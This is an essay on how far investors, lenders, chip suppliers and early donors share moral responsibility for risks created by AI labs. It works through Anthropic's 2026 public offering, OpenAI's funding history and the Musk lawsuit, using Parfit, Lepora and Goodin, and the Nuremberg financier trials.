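Investors sometimes refuse to fund an AI company, but a refusal can make little difference. In early 2026 Anthropic approached 1789 Capital, a venture firm that supports President Trump and has one of his sons as a partner. The *Wall Street Journal* reported, in another story republished by Mint, that the firm considered investing at least $100 million but declined because it disliked Anthropic's criticism of Trump, its hiring of former Biden officials and its lobbying for AI regulation. Anthropic still raised the $30 billion it wanted, from investors including Founders Fund, the Singaporean fund GIC and Coatue.

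This is about as close to an experiment as the subject allows. An investor refused, and the round still reached its target. But the sum at stake was only 0.3% to 3.3% of the total, and the reasons for refusing were specific to one firm. If an investor refuses because of something that also worries everybody else, such as a serious safety incident, the others are likely to refuse as well. The chance of replacing any investor, including one who invests anyway, is then much lower.

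OpenAI's fundraising in the autumn of 2026 shows that a leading lab can struggle to raise the money it wants. In September the company wanted $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and by October the valuation had fallen to $1.25 trillion. At the start of November the *Financial Times* reported that the target was now $20 billion, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had secured $11 billion and that some large investors were unenthusiastic. The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 bln* (2026) summarises both reports. A month later the *Financial Times*, citing six people familiar with the matter, reported that the company was still struggling to complete the round and had extended the deadline for joining it.

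This was a big change because, according to Exame, OpenAI's rounds had usually exceeded their targets since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the company had raised $122 billion earlier in 2026. So how replaceable an investor is depends on the lab and the month. Someone who put $2 billion into OpenAI in November 2026, when it was $9 billion short, was much harder to replace than someone who put the same sum into Anthropic's offering two weeks later.

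Suppose the chance of replacement for that OpenAI investor was only 30%. His centrality would still be less than 0.7, because OpenAI might have managed without the $2 billion. Its operating loss in the latest quarter was about $13.5 billion, so $2 billion covers roughly two weeks of losses, or somewhat longer in cash terms because the loss includes pay in shares. OpenAI could also try to borrow, and it planned to go public in the first half of 2027. If a $2 billion shortfall had a one in 20 chance of preventing the wrong, his centrality would be 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. That is still seven times the 0.005 scored by a fund that put the same amount into a popular round.

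The two fundraisings may also be connected. Exame reports that Anthropic's offering increased the pressure on OpenAI, partly because investors could now compare the companies' losses. If investors have a limited amount to spend on AI labs, someone who buys Anthropic's shares may be taking money from OpenAI. That could help justify the purchase, though it doesn't reduce their contribution to any wrong Anthropic does.

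### Buying shares that somebody else owns

About 98% of the $93.5 billion raised in the offering went to Anthropic, and buyers could not choose to buy existing holders' shares instead. Since 19 November, when the shares began trading on Nasdaq, ordinary purchases have been secondary, meaning that the money goes to the selling shareholder. Someone who bought in the offering may therefore have a much stronger claim to have funded the lab than someone who paid a similar price a day later.

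A secondary purchase can still help a lab through the share price. If the price is high, Anthropic can issue fewer shares to raise the same sum later or to hire staff. People were also willing to pay $83 partly because they expected to be able to sell their shares. Later buyers as a group therefore matter to the offering's success, although any one of them has almost no effect on it.

Financial economists have tried to measure what happens when investors refuse to hold a company's shares. In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen start from the idea that somebody has to own every share. If some investors refuse, the others must hold more of the company than they would like, and they want a higher expected return for the extra risk. That return is the company's cost of capital, the return it has to offer in order to raise money by selling shares. In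 a simple version of the model:

Rise in cost of capital = q/(1 − q) × (1 − ρ²) × w × v × m

Here q is the fraction of all investors' wealth held by the refusers, so q/(1 − q) is the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's. The correlation between the company's returns and those of other shares is ρ. When ρ is high, investors can easily swap the company's shares for others and need little compensation. The company's share of the whole market is w, the ratio of the variance of its returns to the variance of the market's is v, and m is the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of something safe.

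Suppose that investors with 10% of all wealth refuse to own a lab that makes up 2% of the market. Suppose also that the lab's share price swings twice as much as the market (so v is 4), that its correlation with other shares is 0.7, and that m is 5%. The return investors require then rises by 0.111 × 0.51 × 0.02 × 4 × 0.05, or about 0.02 percentage points. If investors value the lab as a stream of profits that grows forever, and the return they require is five points above the growth rate, its share price falls by just under 0.5%. On an $83 share that is about 37 cents. Anthropic would have raised about $0.4 billion less out of $91.6 billion.

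Berk and van Binsbergen's own estimates are just as discouraging for people who refuse to invest on principle. They calculate that existing ethical investing raises the cost of capital by less than 0.005 percentage points. To raise it by a full percentage point, the refusers would need more than 80% of all investable wealth. Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales reach a similar conclusion in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). In their model, selling the shares of harmful companies produces the best outcome for society only if everyone cares a good deal about the harm, because selfish investors buy what the others sell.

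Some newer evidence points the other way. *Climate Capitalists* (2023), by Niels Gormsen, Kilian Huber and Sangmin Oh, examines what managers tell investors about their companies' cost of capital. Green and polluting companies reported about the same cost before 2016, but afterwards green companies reported one about a percentage point lower on average. That difference is hundreds of times the effect Berk and van Binsbergen estimated. Managers' perceptions may be wrong, and governments were also putting more pressure on polluters in those years, so investors may not account for the whole gap. But managers decide what to build using the cost they believe they face, so a broad movement of investors quite possibly matters more than the standard model implies.

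The model also assumes that other investors will readily buy the shares that some refuse, at only a slightly lower price. That is reasonable for shares that trade every day, but less so when a lab needs tens of billions of dollars within a few weeks, as OpenAI found. So the research is strong evidence that one person who buys an AI lab's shares on the stock exchange makes almost no difference to the lab, and weaker evidence about large investors in a private round.

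### Many hands

Suppose a fund bought $1 billion of Anthropic's shares, about 1% of the offering, and there was a 95% chance that others would have bought them at about the same price. Otherwise Anthropic would have had $1 billion less. Suppose the shortfall would have had a 10% chance of stopping it from endangering people, a high estimate given how much cash it had. The fund's centrality is then 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, while the offering as a whole scores 0.5, a hundred times as much. Each buyer's money made almost no difference, even if the buyers together made a large one.

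Dividing a group's score among its members gives the wrong score for each buyer. If a project needs all ten of its backers, each of them scores 1, and so does the group. If any nine would be enough, each backer's money may be unnecessary and score close to 0, yet the group still scores 1. Derek Parfit criticises this way of sharing out the total in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines that four people are enough to work a lift that will save 100 trapped miners, and a fifth person is ready to help. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten people by yourself. If you count your share of the total, helping with the lift saves 25 lives. But the miners will be saved without you, so you should save the ten.

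Centrality fits Parfit's argument well because it measures how likely it was that the outcome depended on this person. The fund that bought 1% of the shares isn't responsible for 1% of the wrong simply because it paid 1% of the money. Its centrality score could be close to 1 if the round would have collapsed without it.

But Parfit also thought it was a mistake to look only at the effects of each single act. New Statesman retells his best-known example, in which a thousand torturers each turn up their own victim's dial a thousand times, which is obviously wrong. In the variation, each torturer presses a button that turns up every victim's dial by one tiny step. Nobody can feel the difference that any one torturer makes, but the victims end the day in agony. Parfit concluded in 1984 that each torturer acts wrongly because his act belongs to a set of acts that together cause great harm. Applied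 to the offering, this would make every buyer answerable for what all the buyers did, however small his own score.

Parfit later changed his mind. *What We Together Do*, a rough draft from March 1988, says that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we together do. Other philosophers have kept arguing about his original claim, and *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) describes two of their views. Frank Jackson thinks that looking only at the effects of single acts is no mistake for someone who judges acts by their consequences. Ben Eggleston thinks it is a mistake, but that Parfit can say so only by allowing that merely taking part matters morally, which Parfit had rejected. So it would be rash to rest a strong charge against small investors on the 1984 chapter alone.

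In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin discuss the problem through the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. Hundreds of planes took part, and Lepora and Goodin put the death toll at 35,000, which is higher than most historians now accept. With so many planes, one pilot's absence might seem to make no difference to the result. They give several answers to this problem, some of which fit investors better than others.

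One answer is that each pilot in an ordinary bombing raid does make things worse, because his bombs usually kill some people whom no other pilot's would have killed. The same applies to investors if the harm a lab can do grows smoothly with its budget. If an extra $1 billion means a slightly larger model and slightly more risk, each buyer adds a little risk unless someone else would have bought in their place. Even if the lab expands in large steps, such as whole data centres, a small buyer has a small chance of making the next step affordable. But companies with plenty of cash can absorb small shortfalls. Anthropic is unlikely to cancel a data centre because it raised $91.5 billion instead of $91.6 billion.

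The Dresden firestorm is harder to explain this way, because it would have started without any one plane's bombs. Lepora and Goodin say that the pilots' actions together constituted the firebombing, which was the wrong itself. They also hold that responsibility for a direct wrong isn't diluted when more people commit it, a remark that appears at the start of *Illustrating one aspect of morality regarding Allied aerial bombing in WW II* (Ratio Juris, 2019). This answer doesn't apply to investors, because they contribute to a lab's wrong without committing it.

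Their remaining answer does apply to investors. An investor is potentially essential, like a marksman in a firing squad, because the other investors' orders might have fallen through. That possibility is enough to make a small investor a contributor, but if it was very unlikely, his centrality is very low.

Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, reaches much the same view about shoppers. He imagines Carla, who buys a dress made by enslaved children from a huge retailer. The retailer would drop the dresses if fewer than 10,000 people bought them, but a million other people do. Katz argues that Carla still contributes, just as each of 10,000 people who throw rocks at a man contributes to his death even though ten rocks would have killed him. But he admits that her contribution is probably very small, and that his argument doesn't establish that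 buying the dress is wrong all things considered.

Katz also considers whether Carla joins in a group action with the retailer, as the Dresden crews did with one another on Kutz's account. He thinks she doesn't, since she wants a dress and has no interest in helping the company make a profit. An investor can't make this defense as easily, because he does want the company to make a profit and gets a share of it. On Kutz's approach that might be enough to make him a participant, however little difference his money makes, though on Lepora and Goodin's he is still only a contributor.

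But a small score can still mean a lot of harm. Suppose the wrong is exposing a billion people to a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, or a million expected deaths. A fund that bought $1 billion of shares and has a centrality of 0.005 then answers for 5,000 of them. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the money, someone who bought ten shares for $830 answers for about 0.004 of an expected death, and probably less if the lab's cash absorbs small losses. Even that is serious when weighed against the profit on ten shares. The defence that somebody else would have paid still leaves the fund with a great deal to justify.

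Fund managers chose to invest in Anthropic on behalf of many of the people whose savings went into the offering. A manager's centrality depends on the size of her whole order, which she could have withheld, and on how many other managers would have followed her if she had. A manager who places a large order and whom others tend to copy may therefore score well above 0.005, while the savers she invests for score close to zero.

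## How close is the money to the dangerous act?

A gift that starts a lab and a payment that arrives as the lab installs its newest chips could be equally hard to replace, and so equally central, but the gift comes many decisions earlier. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin measure proximity by the "chance and choice nodes" that remain between a contribution and the wrong, not by physical distance. These nodes are the points where events could go differently or somebody could decide differently.

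They think distance reduces complicity because it makes the wrong less certain. If a locksmith teaches an evening class on opening safes and one of his students robs a bank ten years later, the robbery may have depended on the class. But when the locksmith taught it, the student had not yet decided to become a robber, found partners or picked a bank with the kind of safe he had learned to open. Someone who sells the gang the combination on the morning of the robbery is much closer to it.

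### Counting the steps

For AI funders, the count ends when a lab imposes serious risk on people without adequate safeguards. That is the assumed wrong, whether or not anybody is later hurt.

Take a donor who pays for a lab's first year, long before it can build anything dangerous. At least seven things still have to happen:

1. Good researchers join the lab.
2. Their research works.
3. The lab decides to build much larger models.
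4. Investors put in billions of dollars, and suppliers sell the lab enough chips.
5. The lab uses the chips to train a new model.
6. The model turns out to be dangerous.
7. The lab goes ahead with that model without adequate safeguards.

When a payment is released as chips are installed, the lab already has its staff, its investors and working hardware. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes an agreement of this kind, in which the chip maker AMD promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as the delivery and deployment of its chips reached agreed milestones. The lab still has to use the chips to train a new model, the model has to turn out dangerous, and the lab has to go ahead anyway. Even the training isn't certain. In AMD's announcement, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown said the company was optimizing the capacity for "training and serving Claude", so some of the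 chips will be used only to answer customers' questions.

If each step had a 70% chance of happening, the donor's gift would have about an 8% chance (0.7⁷) of leading to the wrong, and the chip payment about a 34% chance (0.7³).

The number of steps means little by itself, though, because it depends on how finely one divides the story. If "good researchers join" is split into two steps, one for the first ten people and one for the next hundred, the donor is eight steps away instead of seven, though her gift hasn't changed. Her 8% stays the same because the two smaller steps together are exactly as likely as the one they replaced.

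### Is distance only a matter of probability?

If distance matters only because it lowers the probability of the wrong, Lepora and Goodin may be counting probability twice, since centrality is already based on it.

On the strict definition, proximity combines centrality with the probability of the wrong. The donor discussed earlier had a centrality of 0.54 because her gift was necessary in seven of the 13 cases, out of 100, in which her lab endangered people. Centrality ignores the 87 cases in which nothing bad happened, but proximity includes them. Multiplying the 13% chance of the wrong by 0.54 gives a proximity of 0.07, the chance that the lab endangers people because of her.

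But Lepora and Goodin also describe centrality more loosely, as depending on how likely a contribution is to be essential. On that reading, the donor's centrality score is already 0.07, and reducing it again for distance would count the 87 harmless cases twice. Distance can also lower centrality, because a lab that loses a gift in its first year has many years to find the money elsewhere.

Anyone who uses the strict ratio needs proximity only to estimate the probability that the money leads to the dangerous act. Once that probability is known, counting the steps between the two adds nothing, unless some kinds of step matter for another reason.

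### Other people's choices

A free choice by somebody else is the usual candidate for what distances a funder from the dangerous act. *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (Bazargan-Forward 2016) points out that philosophers who write about "intervening agency" have mostly asked whether such a choice makes the earlier person's conduct less bad.

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic argument that another person's intervening choice matters in *Causation in the Law* (1959). A man throws a lit cigarette into some bracken, which catches fire. The flames are about to die out when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say that the stranger caused the forest fire and the smoker didn't. If an ordinary breeze had spread the flames, the smoker would have caused it. The difference is that the stranger's act was free, deliberate and informed.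 It can't be a difference in probability, because the breeze and the stranger might have been equally likely.

The defence that a funder's money became dangerous only because of what the lab did is weaker than it seems.

Complicity always involves somebody else's free choice. Capps describes an influential 1985 argument by the legal scholar Sanford Kadish that the common law treats an accomplice as guilty of the principal's crime, and not of one of her own, because of the doctrine of intervening causes. The free choice explains why a funder is a contributor and not a principal, but not why five free choices should excuse him more than one. John Gardner, a philosopher of law, argues in *Complicity and causality* that nobody can be complicit in a wrong without making a difference to it. On his account, an accomplice makes that difference through what the principal does, so the contribution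 works through the principal's choice.

Hart and Honoré's rule also fits badly when the later choice is what the earlier person paid for. *Proximate Cause in Moore's Act and Crime* (Katz 2022, not the Katz who wrote about shoppers) quotes the legal philosopher Michael Moore on a man called Martin. He got drunk, police officers put him in a public place, and he was charged with being drunk in public. Moore says the officers' act was an intervening cause, so Martin's drinking was not the proximate cause of his being drunk in public. That seems right, because he hadn't planned to go there. Anthropic's first investors, by contrast, knew that it meant to build more powerful AI. When it hired researchers, raised more money and bought chips, it was carrying out the plan they had paid for.

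The choice also has to be informed, and staff who don't realise that a model is dangerous haven't knowingly chosen to create the danger. Hart and Honoré also accept that some people have a duty to guard against other people's choices. A decorator who should have locked a client's house but didn't is responsible for the theft that follows, even though the thief acted freely. A foundation that funds a lab in order to make AI safer might be in a similar position, especially if it has a seat on the board.

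Still, many people seem to treat the last person to act as the most responsible. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado asked participants about one agent who instructs another to do something harmful. Participants judged the agent who carried out the instruction to be more causally responsible, more blameworthy and more deserving of punishment. Funders don't normally instruct a lab to do anything dangerous, so people might judge them more leniently than the instructor. But the experiment compared an instructor with the person who acted, so it is weaker evidence of how people would compare two contributors at different distances from the harm.

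A reasonable compromise is to give funders some extra credit for free choices that they had good reason to think would go the other way. The obvious example is step seven, the lab's decision to go ahead without adequate safeguards, which comes between the wrong and both the funder who gave the first gift and the one who paid when the chips arrived. On this view, the gap between the two funders is mostly a difference in probability, and is much smaller than a count of seven steps against three suggests. A funder who thought from the beginning that the lab was likely to be reckless gets no credit even for step seven.

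### Suppliers who are also shareholders

Some of Anthropic's largest investors sell it the computing power that it needs to train its models. Anthropic named seven suppliers that bought its shares alongside the public offering, five of which already sold it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Together with Amazon, which had invested earlier, the main ones are:

- **Amazon** rents Anthropic cloud computing and chips of its own design. It invested about $8 billion from 2023 and another $5 billion in 2026, and may add up to $20 billion more, according to Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*.
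- **Google** supplies TPUs, chips that it developed for AI. In April 2026 it committed up to $40 billion, a quarter of it immediately.
- **Broadcom** develops TPUs with Google and leases equipment to Anthropic. It bought about $1 billion of shares in November 2026 and has agreed to lend far more.
- **Microsoft** rents Anthropic capacity on its Azure cloud and pledged up to $5 billion in late 2025.
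- **Nvidia** makes the most widely used AI chips and pledged up to $10 billion at the same time as Microsoft.
- **AMD** is to supply up to two gigawatts of its chips, about as much as two large nuclear reactors could power. Tom's Hardware's *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* expects the first half of them to be running by the middle of 2027.

Converge Digest's *Anthropic raises $65B as its AI infrastructure buildout accelerates* lists up to five gigawatts of new computing capacity with Amazon and another five with Google and Broadcom.

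Much of the money goes back to the companies that invested it. When Microsoft and Nvidia made their investment pledges, Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Azure, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. That is six dollars for each dollar Microsoft might invest. Anthropic also promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over ten years, against at most $33 billion from Amazon. By contrast, AMD gave its customer OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, for up to about 10% of AMD.

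Broadcom's loan is the most direct case, because Anthropic can use it only to pay for computing power. Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* reports that the loan could cover about a third of a $125.2 billion, five-year lease of TPU capacity. The loan notes can also be converted into shares.

A supplier that invests contributes both money and chips, and the chips may matter more. Anthropic has said that computing capacity will stay scarce for the foreseeable future, according to cash.ch's *Broadcom leiht Anthropic Milliarden für Anmietung seiner Chips*. It also warned that Broadcom's position as both supplier and lender could affect Anthropic's access to computing power. Anthropic could easily replace one shareholder's cash with another's, but nobody can quickly replace several gigawatts of TPUs. If Amazon sold all its shares but kept renting out its data centres,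 it would be about as close to Anthropic's next model as it is now.

### Money for chips and money for anything

An ordinary shareholder's money goes into the lab's general funds, and the lab decides what to buy, which adds one more choice to the chain. But that choice is easy to predict. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. With revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion, its operating costs were about $17 billion, so compute and infrastructure made up just over half.

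An earmark changes what a lab buys only when it exceeds what the lab would have spent on that item anyway. Say a lab has $10 billion and plans to spend $6 billion on chips and $4 billion on everything else. If an investor adds $2 billion that the lab may spend only on chips, the lab can put it towards the planned $6 billion and use $2 billion of its own money however it likes. Similarly, if a donor pays for safety research that the lab would have funded itself, her gift frees money for chips.

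AMD's milestones determine when it has to pay, but they don't earmark the money, which Anthropic can spend on salaries. Some triggers have little to do with chips. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, although UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that Google and AMD also link part of their money to lease obligations or to getting their equipment running. Money that depends on revenue is probably no closer to the training of a dangerous model than money from the public offering.

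A general investor is therefore only slightly further from the dangerous act than one who pays for chips. Earmarking matters more to the responsibility factor than to proximity, because a lender whose loan can be spent only on computing power can hardly claim not to have known what it was for.

### Lenders and donors at Nuremberg

American judges faced similar questions when they tried German businessmen at Nuremberg. In 1947 they convicted the steel magnate Friedrich Flick and his associate Otto Steinbrinck of supporting the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps. According to the trial volume reproduced by the Mazal Library, both men belonged to the "Circle of Friends" of the SS leader, Heinrich Himmler, and each gave about 100,000 Reichsmarks a year.

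The Circle requested the payments for cultural purposes, according to a statement in the Nuernberg Military Tribunal's record. Flick and Steinbrinck mainly pleaded lack of knowledge, but the tribunal found that each had given Himmler "a blank check". The judges had no doubt that some of the money helped to maintain a criminal organisation, and thought it immaterial "whether it was spent on salaries or for lethal gas". In the Mazal Library's copy of the judgment, they reduced the blame because both men had reason to fear the regime, did not believe in the Party's ideologies and had helped Jewish friends to emigrate.

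In 1949 a different panel of judges tried Karl Rasche, the spokesman of the Dresdner Bank's managing board. His bank had lent very large sums to SS companies that used concentration camp prisoners, and to agencies that took part in the forced resettlement of conquered populations. The judges acquitted him on the charge that covered resettlement, although they found that he must have known what the loans were for. They reasoned that a bank sells money as a merchant sells building materials, and that the merchant commits no crime by selling to a builder who will put the house to unlawful use. In their view, the interest was only the price of the credit, and the bank did not become a partner in the business. They said such loans might well deserve moral condemnation, but they were not prepared to call them a violation of international law. On the separate charge of slave labour, they found too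 little evidence that he had made the lending decisions or known about illegal labour. They convicted him of plunder and of membership of the SS.

Proximity doesn't explain these verdicts. A loan to a company that uses prisoners as laborers is closer to the crime than a gift to a general fund, yet the donors went to prison for their gifts and Rasche was not convicted for the loans. The difference between lending and giving doesn't fully explain the verdicts either. Dresdner Bank also gave money to Himmler every year, partly at Rasche's insistence. His judges refused to convict him of crimes against civilians for these gifts because nothing showed he knew of an unlawful use, whereas Flick's judges had thought it didn't matter how the money was used.

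The case of another banker, Emil Puhl of the Reichsbank, illustrates proximity better. The judges who tried Rasche acquitted Puhl over loans, including 8 million Reichsmarks in 1939, to an SS company set up to use camp labour, because his superior had made the decisions. But they convicted him of arranging for the bank to receive and dispose of property stolen from camp prisoners. He had gone beyond his ordinary duties and told staff to handle it secretly.

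These rulings are only a rough guide to blame for funding an AI lab. The judges in Flick's case could ignore how Himmler spent the money because the SS was a criminal organisation, and even paying its staff kept it going. A lab that does wrong by building one reckless model also does a lot of harmless work, so it matters how much of the money reaches that model. The judges in Rasche's case were deciding what was criminal, and explicitly left the moral question open.

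Their reasoning does suggest a difference between suppliers, though. A company that only sells chips to a lab, or lends to it at a fixed rate, can use the merchant's defence, however strong or weak that is. Broadcom charges interest on its notes like any lender, but it also owns about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. The judges said a bank was not a partner, but a shareholder comes much closer to being one.

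## Does it matter when the money was given?

Friedrich Flick and Otto Steinbrinck paid Himmler every year. Each payment came too late to contribute to the SS's crimes of the year before, but helped keep the SS going for the next. Timing is therefore harder to grade when a wrong goes on for years, because the same payment can come after some of it and before the rest.

### Paying after the wrong

In *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin say that condoning a wrongful act can help sustain a wrongful practice, and so contribute to what the wrongdoer does later. A jeweller who buys a stolen necklace the day after a burglary didn't cause that burglary, unless the burglar was counting on him to buy. But he has given the burglar money to live on and shown him that he can sell whatever he steals next.

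Gardner points out that Solzhenitsyn's principle, that evil may come into the world but not through oneself, leaves out "complicity after the fact". The principle concerns how a wrong comes about, not what people do once it has happened. That limit makes sense for a single burglary. In a series of burglaries it excludes very little, because the jeweller's payment after one burglary also comes before the next.

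A lab that endangers people probably does so again with each dangerous model. Someone who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 can't have contributed to anything its models did in July, but the money can help pay for the next model. Buyers can also show the lab's managers that what its models did in July doesn't hurt their fundraising. One small buyer can hardly do that alone, though an investor whom others watch might.

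### Does the date matter in itself?

Early money is usually more necessary than late money, because a new lab has fewer people willing to fund it. Early funders also usually know less, because nobody has yet seen what the lab will do. The first difference raises a funder's grade of complicity and the second lowers it, and either effect is easy to mistake for an effect of timing itself.

Suppose two people give the same sum to the same lab, one in its second year and one in its tenth. Both are equally hard to replace, and neither can get the money back. Both have read the same reliable forecast of what the lab will do with the money and how likely disaster is. It is hard to see why either should bear more blame than the other.

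The date of a payment probably adds little of its own to the grade. It does determine which wrongs the payment could have contributed to, since an unexpected payment made after a wrong has ended contributes nothing to it. Someone who pays while the wrong is going on usually deserves more blame because he can see it, but the formula already includes that in the responsibility factor. Marking him down again for timing would count the same fact twice.

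The usual pattern also has exceptions. A late investor can be hard to replace, as OpenAI's troubled round showed, and an early one can be extremely well informed, Elon Musk being the best example.

### OpenAI's first donors

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself that December as a non-profit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. It named its donors as Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, Infosys and YC Research. Together they had committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years.

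Most of the $1 billion OpenAI announced never arrived. According to OpenAI (2024), Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding hopeless, and said he would cover whatever others didn't provide. OpenAI says it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. Reports of Musk's later lawsuit put his share at $38 million. TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI Funding Controversy*, which relies on tax filings, gives a total of $133.2 million up to 2021, with nothing from YC Research.

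The pledge may have mattered separately from the payments. A researcher choosing between OpenAI and Google in early 2016 would have seen a charity with $1 billion behind it. Somebody who publicly joined the pledge and paid nothing may have contributed more than somebody who quietly gave a modest sum.

Lepora and Goodin's test depends on what the donors could and should have known, and in 2015 there were two relevant things to know. One was that powerful AI could be dangerous. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it expected AI, in the extreme case, to match people at virtually every intellectual task, and that it was hard to imagine how much damage such a system could do if "built or used incorrectly". Any donor who had read the announcement had therefore been warned of the danger.

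The other was that OpenAI might impose that danger on people without adequate safeguards, and the donors had much less evidence of this. OpenAI had promised to put a good outcome for everybody above its own interest, and its legal form seemed to support the promise. The danger also looked distant. In a February 2016 email to Musk, Altman and Brockman, which OpenAI later published, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing. He thought large clusters of computers were well worth having but less important than good people. Even the best-informed donors therefore had some reason to expect a research institute with moderate costs.

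On this evidence, the donors of 2015 knew they were funding something potentially dangerous, but had a fairly good excuse for not expecting recklessness. The excuse is partial, because founders' promises are weak evidence of how a new organisation will behave once it has something valuable to sell.

### When the recipient changes its plan

OpenAI says it began calculating in early 2017 how much computing power human-level AI would need, and concluded that the computing would cost billions of dollars a year. The founders didn't think a charity could raise that much. In notes of a September 2017 call, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk asks how to turn the non-profit into "essentially philanthropic endeavor and is B-corp or C-corp or something". By a B-corp they meant a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside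 profit. Sutskever suggested that the company's mission could be to minimise existential risk by building friendly AI.

The talks failed because Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. He suspended his quarterly donations, and Hoffman paid for salaries and operations in the meantime. Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, and left in February 2018 after telling the others that their chance of success was zero. Altman later testified that OpenAI had been running "on a shoestring", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a running account of the trial. OpenAI had hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 but raised just under $50 million. Its major donors included Hoffman's foundation, Moskovitz's foundation, Amazon Web Services and Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm.

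Brockman's diary helps to date the donations. In November 2017 he recorded Musk's complaint that he hadn't expected to provide 70% of the cash. If that figure was accurate, OpenAI had received at most about $64 million by then, since Musk never gave more than $45 million. In that case, at least half of the $133.2 million came later, when the charity's leaders already doubted that a charity could do the job.

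Those leaders were careful about what they promised. Brockman wrote in the same diary that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the non-profit, because that would be a lie if they became a company three months later. OpenAI says he and Sutskever were still willing to keep it a charity if it could raise enough money, and that Musk and his staff knew what they preferred.

An ordinary donor in 2018 could not have found any of this out, so the private talks don't count against that donor. Open Philanthropy, which had a seat on the board, could at least have asked how the charity meant to pay for its computers.

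In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the non-profit's control, and Microsoft became its partner. OpenAI called the subsidiary a "capped-profit" company because investors could earn only up to a set multiple of their money. In October 2025 OpenAI turned it into a public benefit corporation, and SoftBank had made part of its investment conditional on this step. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company and owns a stake that OpenAI values at about $130 billion. One critic quoted in Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* worries that the foundation and the company are still tied by shared leadership, governance and money. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, sees the connection as an advantage because the charity gains when the company does well.

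The donors are supposed to have contributed to recklessness, and charities and companies can both be reckless or careful. Becoming a company matters if it made recklessness more likely, by bringing in investors who want a return and enough money to build much larger models.

A donor is therefore responsible for the chance of such a change that a careful person would have seen when the donor gave. Suppose that in 2015 this person would have put the chance of OpenAI becoming a commercial company at 20%, and its chance of endangering people at 30% as a company and 5% as a charity. The overall chance of endangering people was then (0.2 × 0.3) + (0.8 × 0.05) = 10%. A well-informed donor in 2018 might have put the chance of a change at 80%. With the other estimates unchanged, the overall chance was then (0.8 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.05) = 25%.

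The 2015 donor's figure stays at 10% even though OpenAI did become a company. It isn't zero, because organisations often change their plans, especially when the original plan turns out to be too expensive. So she can't deny all responsibility for what the company did just because she funded a charity.

### The lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, claiming they had broken the trust on which he gave his money and had enriched themselves at his expense. He accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting them. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the restructuring and make the defendants pay billions of dollars. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) puts the sum at more than $130 billion, to go to the non-profit, while CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* gives $150 billion. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his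 donations came with no commitment that it would remain a non-profit, and that he had himself pushed for a for-profit arm.

On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury in Oakland, California, found unanimously, after deliberating for less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims. Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* reports that the law allowed three years for the charity claim and two for the enrichment claim. Musk had argued that he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, but the jury found that he had known about the conduct as early as 2021.

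Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), published in the summer, still described that appeal as promised. The appeal it reported as under way was in a separate case, in which Musk's company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

The legal test sounds much like Lepora and Goodin's. According to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026), the court found that years before he sued, Musk knew, "or reasonably should have known", that OpenAI was becoming a business. But the jury was deciding when the time limit for suing began. For complicity, the relevant date is when he paid, and he had suspended his regular donations in 2017. Knowing that OpenAI was becoming a business also isn't the same as knowing that it would be dangerous.

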